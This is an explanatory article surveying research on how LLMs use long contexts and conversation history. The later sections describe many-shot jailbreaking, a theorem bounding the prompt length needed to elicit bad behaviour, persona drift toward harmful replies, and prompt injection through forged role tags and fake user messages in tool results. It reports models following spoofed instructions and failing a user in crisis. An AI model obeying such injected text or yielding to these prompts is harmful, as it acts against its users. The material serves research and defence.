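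Lee and colleagues averaged the scores with the harmonic mean, which makes these falls look larger because it gives the lowest scores the most weight. The smaller model scored only 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. With an ordinary average, its score falls by about 45 per cent instead of 80.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls by about 29 per cent instead of 38.3. The effect differs widely between tasks. Hard distractors reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition mathematics only from 87.7 to 83.2, but they reduced its score on questions that require combining several documents from 84.0 to 33.0.

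Training can make models rely more on the documents in their context window, even when the documents don't help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian search company Yandex, describes a model trained on long documents followed by questions that the documents answered. Yandex then tested the model on factual questions, with and without related documents that did not contain the answer. The documents reduced scores by 30 to 40 per cent relative to the scores without them. After Yandex added training examples with irrelevant documents, the reduction was 10 per cent.

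The model could answer some of these questions from its weights, but the documents led it away from those answers. This was an internal test of a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so the percentages may differ in a finished product.

Lee and colleagues found that some kinds of training help and others do harm. With hard distractors, a revised prompt raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only from 24.6 to 25.0. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, lowered the score to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on examples and receives rewards for good results, raised it to 31.5 with rewards for correct answers only, and to 33.4 with an additional reward for picking out the helpful information.

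### Models released in 2026

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tests newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each context describes scientific papers and the papers they cite, all too recent for the models to have seen in training. The model has to work out, for example, whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. The rest of the context is filler, such as code, essays, books or Wikipedia text, or a separate group of papers unconnected to the first.

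Neither the type of filler nor a higher reasoning setting reliably affected accuracy. But when the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than random guessing on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". Tran and Saparov conclude that the models often stop searching before they reach the answer, even though every fact they need is in the window.

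These results suggest that the kind of unrelated text surrounding the facts a recent model needs makes little difference to its answers. They are less informative about rival statements, because none of the fillers contradicts the citations and a model that is already guessing has little accuracy left to lose. A test that includes such statements is needed to learn whether one outdated quote for the same desks would mislead these models as easily as a second river code misled Qwen2.5-1.5B.

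## Why do earlier turns shape later answers?

Some of the text in a conversation goes out of date, for example when the user changes a requirement or one of the model's guesses turns out to be wrong. The application resends the whole conversation with every new message, including the model's old replies.

### One conversation, call by call

Suppose the purchasing assistant has read the three suppliers' emails and recommends Supplier B, the cheapest, assuming that delivery in six weeks is soon enough. The manager asks how much cheaper B is than A, then mentions that the new office opens in five weeks. The table shows what the model receives when it writes each reply. The token counts are again invented.

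| Reply | The manager's latest message | What the model receives | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommends B | Compare the quotes and recommend one | Instructions, request, emails | 6,740 |
| 2. "2,500 euros" | How much cheaper is B than A? | All of the above, reply 1, the question | 7,120 |
| 3. Not yet written | The office opens in five weeks | All of the above, reply 2, the new message | 7,185 |

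Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the manager's messages, and a₁ and a₂ the first two replies. Leaving aside the instructions and emails, the input for the third reply is:

H₃ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)

When the model writes the third reply, it can attend directly to the tokens of a₁. It also wrote a₂ with a₁ in the window, so a₁ can influence the third reply through a₂. The right recommendation is now Supplier A, because B would deliver a week late and C costs 3,000 euros more than A. But the window still contains a 360-token reply under the assistant's role tag that recommends B, and only one short message that counts against that recommendation.

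### What the history makes possible

The manager's third message does not mention desks or suppliers, so the model can interpret it only because the earlier turns are in its input. Corrections and preferences depend on the history in the same way. If the manager asks at the start for prices without tax, that instruction is still in the window ten messages later, unless the application has dropped or summarised it.

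Users also refer to the model's own replies. Huang and colleagues reproduce a real conversation in which the user asked for references to support a text and then complained that the second one was not working. The model can tell which reference the user meant only from its earlier reply.

A model that ignored earlier turns would be bad at conversation. Models need to use the parts of the history that still apply and disregard the rest, but they often fail to do this.

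### Accuracy falls when a task arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models do when the user gives the details of a task gradually. The researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool use, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries, and split each one into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the numbers. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

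Across 15 models, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when a task was split across several messages than when it came in one. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming. When the team put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95 per cent of their original scores, so rewording the task into pieces explains little of the loss. The number of pieces also mattered little in a smaller experiment, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable as soon as the information took two messages.

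The same two models lost almost no performance when they translated a document two sentences at a time. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation unchanged, but a late detail in a math problem or a database query can change the whole answer.

Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and compared the best runs with the worst. In conversation, the score at the 90th percentile, which represents a model's best runs, fell by 16 per cent, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still solve a task, but success depended on how the particular conversation went. Minimizing sampling randomness for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

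The timing of the first complete answer helps to explain this. In the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and tasks where models answer early may differ in other ways. But it fits the explanation Laban and colleagues propose, that the model fills gaps with assumptions and then relies on them even after the user has supplied the real details. Even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer than those written from a single message, which suggests that they kept parts of earlier attempts.

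### Clarifications, and changes that the user rejects

Users also sometimes consider a change and then decide against it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Intent-Eval, a test that measures how this affects the final answer. Its 414 tasks are adapted from Laban and colleagues' programming, database, tool-use and mathematics tasks. In one, a chef buys 4 bags of onions that weigh 50 pounds each, at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the cost.

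The user reveals these details over several turns, and the versions differ in what happens after the user mentions the number of bags. In one version, the user asks two harmless questions, such as why the number of bags matters. In another, the user suggests 2 bags instead and then accepts or rejects the suggestion. The user then gives the remaining details, and only the final answer is scored. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models over all 414 tasks.

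| How the user presents the task | Correct answer for the onions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 300 dollars | 91.7 |
| Spread over turns | 300 dollars | 55.4 |
| Spread over turns, with two clarifying questions | 300 dollars | 51.0 |
| Spread over turns, with a change the user accepts | 150 dollars | 49.9 |
| Spread over turns, with a change the user rejects | 300 dollars | 47.4 |

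Compared with the uninterrupted conversation, the clarifying questions lowered scores by 4.4 points and the rejected change lowered them by 8.1. Both add two user messages, so the rejected proposal lowered scores by about 3.6 points more than harmless discussion of the same detail. The models scored 90.9 when the user stated the new version directly, so the changed tasks were not harder in themselves.

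A rejected change also lowered accuracy within a single message, from 91.7 to 84.2, when Chen and colleagues added the proposal and its rejection to the end of the complete task. A single message contains no earlier replies, so the model's own words cannot be the whole explanation. The rejected number probably acts as a competing statement, like the second river code in Liu's experiment.

The team also examined 748 cases, from ten models, in which a model solved the uninterrupted task but failed after a rejected change. The rejected detail appeared in 60 per cent of these wrong responses. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, had to compare the pay of two people who each complete 20 tasks. The user suggested raising one person's rate from 0.80 to 0.90 dollars per task, then rejected the idea, but the model calculated with 0.90 and answered 8 dollars instead of 6. The 60 per cent figure includes responses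 that mentioned the rejected detail only in an explanation, so it probably overestimates how often the detail caused the error.

Repeated rejections lower accuracy further. In four of the smaller models, accuracy was 47.6 per cent without interruption, 32.2 per cent after one rejected proposal and 26.8 per cent after four. Four rounds of clarifying questions reduced it less, to 39.5 per cent.

### Where some models hold up

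Some models did much better on the programming tasks, where the proposed change was always to rename the function. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One message | Spread over turns | With clarifying questions | With an accepted change | With a rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 88 | 58 | 88 | 81 |
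| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 25 | 21 | 16 | 10 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash did not lose much accuracy on programming when the task was spread over several turns. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational and agentic programming may be responsible, but they did not test this. Both models lost far more on other tasks. Luna's accuracy on tool use fell from 86.5 to 41.3 per cent, and DeepSeek's accuracy on database queries fell from 92.5 to 36.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 30 points on programming when the user merely asked about the function's name.

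The database results also suggest that part of the loss comes from the test. Five of the eight models, which differ greatly in size, scored between 42 and 43 per cent on the uninterrupted conversations. That would be surprising if the score depended only on each model's ability to follow a conversation. Errors by the simulated user are an unlikely cause, because a manual check found that 98.6 per cent of its messages conveyed the intended detail. Both studies also use the same source tasks and a simulated user that gives one detail at a time, so Intent-Eval does not independently confirm that performance drops as much with real users.

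### How an early mistake reaches a later answer

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's own mistakes affect its later answers by controlling how many mistakes were in the context window. In their task, the window starts with a dictionary that assigns a number to each word in a set. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

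Qwen3-32B, an open model, became less accurate per turn as a conversation went on when Sinha and colleagues tested it on keeping a running total. It was almost always right on the first turn, but its chance of getting every turn right fell below one half within 15 turns. If a model's accuracy per turn stayed constant at p, its chance of getting t turns in a row right would be pᵗ, which falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) turns, or 69 turns when p is 0.99. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a single old error could not account for the decline.

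The researchers then wrote the model's side of the conversation and chose how many of the past answers were wrong. With a flawless history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the conversation. The more errors they put in the history, the further accuracy fell at the same turn. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and found that larger models were no less prone to it. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce probable continuations, and the probable continuation of a transcript full of mistakes includes more mistakes.

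Models also reuse earlier reasoning when there is no run of errors to imitate. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Xingwu Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate how closely each final reply followed the structure and reasoning of the reply before it. Most followed it closely, to about the same degree whether the final answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o also judged that 70 to 90 per cent of the wrong final answers originated in earlier replies, not in a new error on the last turn.

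That percentage depends on GPT-4o's judgement of what caused each error. It also covers only tasks that the model usually solved when it had all the information in one message. A reply that needs one correction should resemble the corrected version, so similarity is not a fault in itself.

Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by removing old replies and comparing the results. In one real conversation, the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a two-dimensional map, and then, three turns later, for code that used t-SNE, a similar method, instead. The model copied the UMAP code's distance setting, the Jaccard metric, into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed from the context window.

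To estimate how often GPT-5.2 carries over errors, invented facts and habits of style from its earlier replies, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies. It flagged 104 of them, or 14 per cent. In 96 of the flagged cases, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the new replies showed the problem. Some would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain all 96, so the content of the earlier replies matters more than their length. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for the replacement text as if it had written it, describing it as unrelated garbage text.

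### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues report that earlier mistakes in the running-total task do not affect recent models that reason before answering. Laban and colleagues, however, found that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept only 64 and 61 per cent of their single-message scores, about the same as the other models. The reasoning models also wrote replies a third longer on average, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

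The difference between the tasks may explain this. In the running-total task, the window always contains everything the model needs, so a reasoning model can look up the number and check the addition instead of following the pattern of its past answers. In a task that arrives in pieces, the model writes its first reply without some of the details, and reasoning cannot supply them. Reasoning could still help on the last turn if the model rebuilt the answer from the user's messages alone, but the reasoning models of 2025 evidently did not do this reliably.

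Intent-Eval includes newer models but capped each reply at 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning, so its results do not show how these models would perform with longer reasoning.

### Restating the task and removing old replies

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating what the user had said. The table gives average scores on the programming, database, tool-use and mathematics tasks.

| How the user presents the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
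|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Every message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| A final message restates all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating everything in the final message recovered about half of the loss. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the one-message version, even though the final message contained all the same information, most likely because the earlier turns, including the model's own attempts, were still in the window. An application also can't tell in advance which message will be the last. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

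Another option is to continue the conversation without the old replies. Huang and colleagues did this with one-sentence summaries, which often matched the full history. They also tried keeping only the latest exchange, and keeping the user's messages but replacing each old reply with a placeholder.

Keeping only the latest exchange also often worked as well as keeping the full history, with about an eighth of the text. Placeholders lowered answer quality somewhat, but they recovered part of the lost accuracy on mathematics problems that arrive in pieces. The method suits those problems because the user's messages contain every detail the model needs. It would fail on the complaint about the second reference. Summaries are a compromise, but they can also preserve an old mistake or hostile text.

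Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 would need its old replies. Including the replies only in those cases kept over 99 per cent of the performance of the full history but still used 87 per cent of the tokens.

### Training models to use the right parts

Two teams used the fact that models do better when they receive a task in one message. Xingwu Chen and colleagues trained small open models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that arrive in pieces. A reply m earned a reward R for being correct (Rᵥ is 1 if it is and 0 if not) and for resembling what the original model would have written with the full task in front of it:

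R = Rᵥ + α · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pₜ is the probability that the original model assigns to the t-th of the n tokens in m when given the whole task in one message, and α is a small constant. A reply that follows a stale assumption tends to score badly, because a model without that assumption in its context would be unlikely to produce it.

The training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77.2 to 90.3 per cent on mathematics problems given in pieces, and from 37.0 to 55.2 per cent on programming tasks, which were not part of the training. When the user first gave wrong details and then corrected them, the training raised accuracy from 81.4 to 89.8 per cent. Teaching a model to hold back its answer until it has enough information worked about as well on tasks given in pieces, but it does not suit conversations with corrections, because they start with a task that looks complete.

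Junle Chen and colleagues used a frozen copy of each model as a teacher. The teacher received the complete task as it stood after the user's decision, while the model in training received the whole conversation. Training reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probabilities for each token of the final answer. Across four open models, this raised average accuracy on conversations from 40.3 to 51.1 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers reached 47.4 per cent.

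Without any interruption, the trained models reached 59.4 per cent, up from 46.1. Before training, the same four models averaged about 85 per cent when they received the tasks in one message, so the method closed roughly a third of the gap. The method helped least with changes that the user rejected, where accuracy rose from 31.5 to 38.6 per cent, slightly below the 39.1 per cent that fine-tuning achieved.

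## Can a long conversation override what a model was trained to do?

Developers train assistants to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help with a crime. A conversation does not change the weights that store this training, but some text in the context window makes the trained behaviour much less probable.

This happens through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or style from examples in the window. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word into French. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, 2024) reports that large numbers of examples can override biases from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On the tasks tested, the examples worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning.

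### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as evidence about which of two behaviours the text calls for. Training sets the prior odds, which are the odds before the model has seen any examples. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by how much more probable the examples are under one behaviour than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

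ln(odds after N examples) = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the weight of the first example, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of later examples falls. If α were 0, every example would have the same weight.

Suppose that after training, a model's odds of answering in rhyme instead of prose are 1 to 1,000, so b is ln(1/1,000), or −6.91. A user then fills the window with past questions that the assistant answered in rhyme. The table uses invented values of γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

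| Examples in rhyme | Evidence from the examples | Log-odds of rhyme | Probability of rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 3.16 | −3.75 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 5.00 | −1.91 | 0.13 |
| 48 | 6.93 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.09 | 0.96 |

The evidence cancels the prior at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), or about 48 examples, and the odds are then even. The probability barely moves at first and then climbs quickly, so a test with ten examples would wrongly suggest that the trained behaviour is secure.

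The formula also shows two ways more training could help. If training lowered the prior odds to 1 in a million, the user would need 191 examples. Halving γ instead would have the same effect. But the number of examples would stop mattering only if training reduced γ to zero.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a narcissist. In some runs they also used activation steering, adding a vector to the model's hidden states to push it towards or away from the character. Steering acted like a change in b. They fitted the formula to the model's answers, leaving out some steering strengths. The formula's predictions for those strengths correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

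The fit is close, but the team had chosen behaviours they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers. It predicts how the odds change, but this doesn't show that the model carries out anything like Bayes' rule internally.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that examples alone could do this. They wrote long fictitious dialogues in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a new request at the end.

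The attack did not work on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's leading model of 2023, with five examples, but it worked consistently with 256. On questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All of these models are now several generations old.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect followed a power law. If L(n) is the average negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply after n examples, then:

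L(n) = C · n^(−d) + K

C sets the starting level, d is the speed of learning from examples, and K is a floor. If C is 8, d is 0.5 and K is zero, L is 8 with one example, 4 with four, 2 with 16 and 1 with 64. These values correspond to probabilities of about 0.0003, 0.02, 0.14 and 0.37.

The same kind of law described how models learned from examples on harmless tests of trivia and common sense. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to learn faster from examples, so they needed fewer to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. Anil and colleagues concluded that removing the weakness may be hard without damaging the model's useful ability to learn from examples.

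This curve differs from Bigelow and colleagues' curve, although each fits the data its own team collected. Neither can therefore be safely used to predict what happens with far more examples than were tested.

Further training, whether ordinary safety training or training on the attack itself, raised C but left d almost unchanged. For the training on the attack, the model saw up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply. In the invented case above, doubling C to 16 would raise the number of examples needed to reach L = 1 from 64 to 256. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, says the training "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

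Delaying the override may be enough if the context window is short. Anil and colleagues tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens without seeing the rate of harmful replies level off, and several current models accept a million tokens.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect in one test. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded on 61 per cent of requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals at the start reduced this only to 54 per cent, but placing a warning of a few sentences before and after the prompt reduced it to 2 per cent. The team had not yet measured how much the warning would harm ordinary use.

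### Training that weakens the examples

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that training can reduce the effect of each additional example in an attack. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 texts, which mixed ordinary conversations with attacks that contained up to 65 examples and ended in a proper reply. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the application strips genuine role tags from the user's text, so attackers have to imitate them with ordinary characters.

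The tests used three sets of harmful questions and one set in which the examples showed an assistant insulting its user. After fine-tuning, adding examples no longer made the bad reply more likely in three of the four sets. In the longest attacks, with 28 or 48 examples, fine-tuning nearly eliminated bad replies, as judged by two other models. Sanitisation alone eliminated them in three sets. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

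These results are the best evidence that Anil and colleagues' finding about d depends on the kind of training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on much longer attacks than Anil and colleagues did, which may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

On one set of harmful questions, the examples still had some effect. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on these questions at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. An attack of that length would fit in the model's context window, since Gao and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with 128,000 tokens in their distractor experiments. Ackerman and Panickssery considered it out of reach because they took the window to be 8,192 tokens.

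The method also needs testing on larger models, since those learned faster from examples in the 2024 experiments.

### Can training ever rule a behaviour out?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will always bring out a behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

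P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

The weight w is small in a well-trained model. Each sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for the behaviour in question, such as politeness, and the average score of sentences from P₋ must be at most g, a negative number, whatever the prompt.

The attacker's prompt consists of sentences drawn from P₋. Each is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by at least β on average when measured in logarithms. After m sentences, the log-odds in favour of P₋ have therefore risen from about −ln(1/w) to at least about β · m − ln(1/w). Once they are large, the model writes almost as P₋ would. To bring the average score below g + ε, for any ε above zero, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

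(1/β) · (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

If w is 1/1,000, β is 2 and ε is 0.1, this comes to 5.3, so six sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds 3.5 sentences. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds ln(n)/β sentences, or 2.3 for 100 answers.

Developers commonly put instructions for good behaviour at the start of the window, and the amount of text an attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own replies also make the attack harder, because earlier replies shape later ones and an early refusal is evidence for P₊.

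The proof depends on several assumptions that may not hold for real models:

- **The components.** Any distribution can be split into two parts on paper, but nobody can extract the parts from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins, such as a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly.
- **Persistence.** Softmax gives every token some probability, so every harmful sentence has some probability too. The theorem requires more than this, namely a component that continues to behave badly after any prompt.
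- **Unlimited evidence.** Each new sentence must continue to favour P₋. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence may shrink as a power law, as it does in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, but the total must still be able to exceed ln(1/w). Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model seems to break this condition for one type of prompt, at least up to 48 examples.
- **Free choice of text.** The theorem allows any text as the prompt. An attacker who uses a chat application can write only inside the user's role tags, and sanitisation made the examples less effective.

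Even if training flattens the effect of one kind of prompt, other kinds may still be harmful, so the third point weakens the case for applying the theorem but doesn't refute it. The theorem also assumes that the context window is long enough, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could be a safeguard.

The theorem shows that a prompt exists and how long it needs to be, but not how hard it is to find. An attacker who can fine-tune an open model to behave badly can easily generate candidate prompts, which is how Wolf and colleagues produced theirs. For Llama 2 13B's chat version and the trait "agreeableness", they estimated the turning point at about three sentences, close to what they observed. But agreeableness is a mild trait and Llama 2 is an old model, and the result gives no estimate of the effort needed to extract dangerous instructions from a current one. It also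 doesn't cover filters that check the model's input or output separately.

Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. In their measurements, β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the same model before safety training.

### Drift that nobody intends

A conversation can also lead a model away from its trained behaviour without the user intending it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its hidden states for each one. They then subtracted the average of the characters from the model's usual state as an assistant. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a reply's position along it indicates how close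 the model is to its usual manner.

The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model as the user. In coding and writing, the models stayed near their usual position. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models and with three different simulated users.

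The position of the model's next reply depended more on the most recent user message than on the model's previous position. A numerical summary of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in that position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models in their usual manner, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away from it.

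In one test, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who facilitates insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary practical questions, Qwen was back near its usual position and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift, but a long conversation gives the user and the model more opportunities to reach subjects that do.

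A model is more likely to give harmful answers the further it moves from its usual manner, but the character it plays also matters. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer a first question in character and then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from Qwen's usual manner, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. The characters "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

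In a longer simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 was cautious at first with a user in distress, but it later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognise an emergency.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues tried activation capping, which changes a hidden state h only when it falls too far from the usual position:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and a state is at 3, the formula adds 2v and brings it back to 5, while a state at 7 stays there. Capping several layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The prompts used to test for harmful replies told the model to adopt a harmful character, and without capping they succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models. A 60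 per cent cut from a rate of 80 per cent would still leave 32 per cent.

The study used simulated users, and it didn't test leading commercial systems or models that reason before answering. But OpenAI described a similar problem with ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that violates the safeguards. This resembles the drift in Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations, although OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

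OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually. According to a press report, Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses in tests on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI measured these gains itself, and because they are relative, they don't show how often the model still responds unsafely.

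## Can a model tell whose words it is reading?

An AI purchasing assistant should forward a quote to the finance office if the manager asks it to, but ignore the same request in a supplier's email. Since the wording can be identical, the model has to distinguish the two requests by their source. Role tags mark the source, and developers train models to give each role a different amount of authority. Text without authority can still control the model's output if the model disregards this ranking or attributes the text to the wrong role.

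### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed that models should rank system text above user text, and user text above tool output. They argued that prompt injections and jailbreaks work largely because models often give a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

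Under the hierarchy, a model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the goals and rules of the higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues call these instructions aligned. For example, if the developer sets up an assistant to sell cars and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the assistant should comply. A misaligned instruction conflicts with the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot continue otherwise. Wallace and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that every instruction in web pages and other tool output is misaligned. The assistant should therefore use the price in Supplier C's email but ignore an instruction there to delete the other quotes.

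Training on such conflicts made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant to attacks, and other developers now train their models similarly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that an application must therefore label text correctly. If it places a stranger's text under a privileged tag, the model's training gives that text more influence.

### Forged tags

Well-built software never turns the content of a message into the special tokens of a role tag. If an email contains the characters of a tag, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens. Without this safeguard, a supplier could write an email that closes the tool message and opens a new one under the user's tag. The model would receive the same tokens as if the manager had written the message, so training could not teach it to tell the difference.

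That is a bug in the application, and the developer can fix it by escaping the text, which means replacing the characters that have a special function. Web developers use the same method against SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. But the escaping has to match the format of the tags. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested Handlebars, a widely used program that inserts text into templates. By default, Handlebars escapes angle brackets and other characters that have a special function in web pages. This breaks any tag built from angle brackets but leaves Markdown headings and labels such as a role name followed by a colon unchanged.

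Rashidi sent four models prompts with forged tags in several formats and counted how often they abandoned their task to print a word the attacker had chosen. With tags in the format of Llama 3, escaping reduced the attack's success on GPT-4o mini from 56 to 12 per cent. With colon labels, the attack succeeded every time, whether or not the labels were escaped. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack. The other three, all older OpenAI models, followed the injected instruction in 88 to 100 per cent of trials even when it had no role markers, so escaping could do little to prevent the attack.

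Rashidi put the whole prompt in a single user message, so the models received the forged tags as ordinary text, not as special tokens. GPT-4o mini was therefore responding to text that only looked like a tag.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that newer models do this too. They put fake user messages into tool results, combining imitation tags with wording typical of a user. They also had the user make each request directly, to separate a model's willingness to carry out the request from its ability to identify the sender. The table gives the percentage of malicious requests that each model carried out in a simulated office.

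| Model | Request from the real user | Same request in a fake user message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 |

Four of the six models obeyed the fake user about as often as the real one. In a second test, with ordinary requests such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 per cent. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, but many applications would filter some of them. Filtering can stop known tag formats, but a model may also respond to variations the developer did not anticipate.

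### Text that sounds like another role

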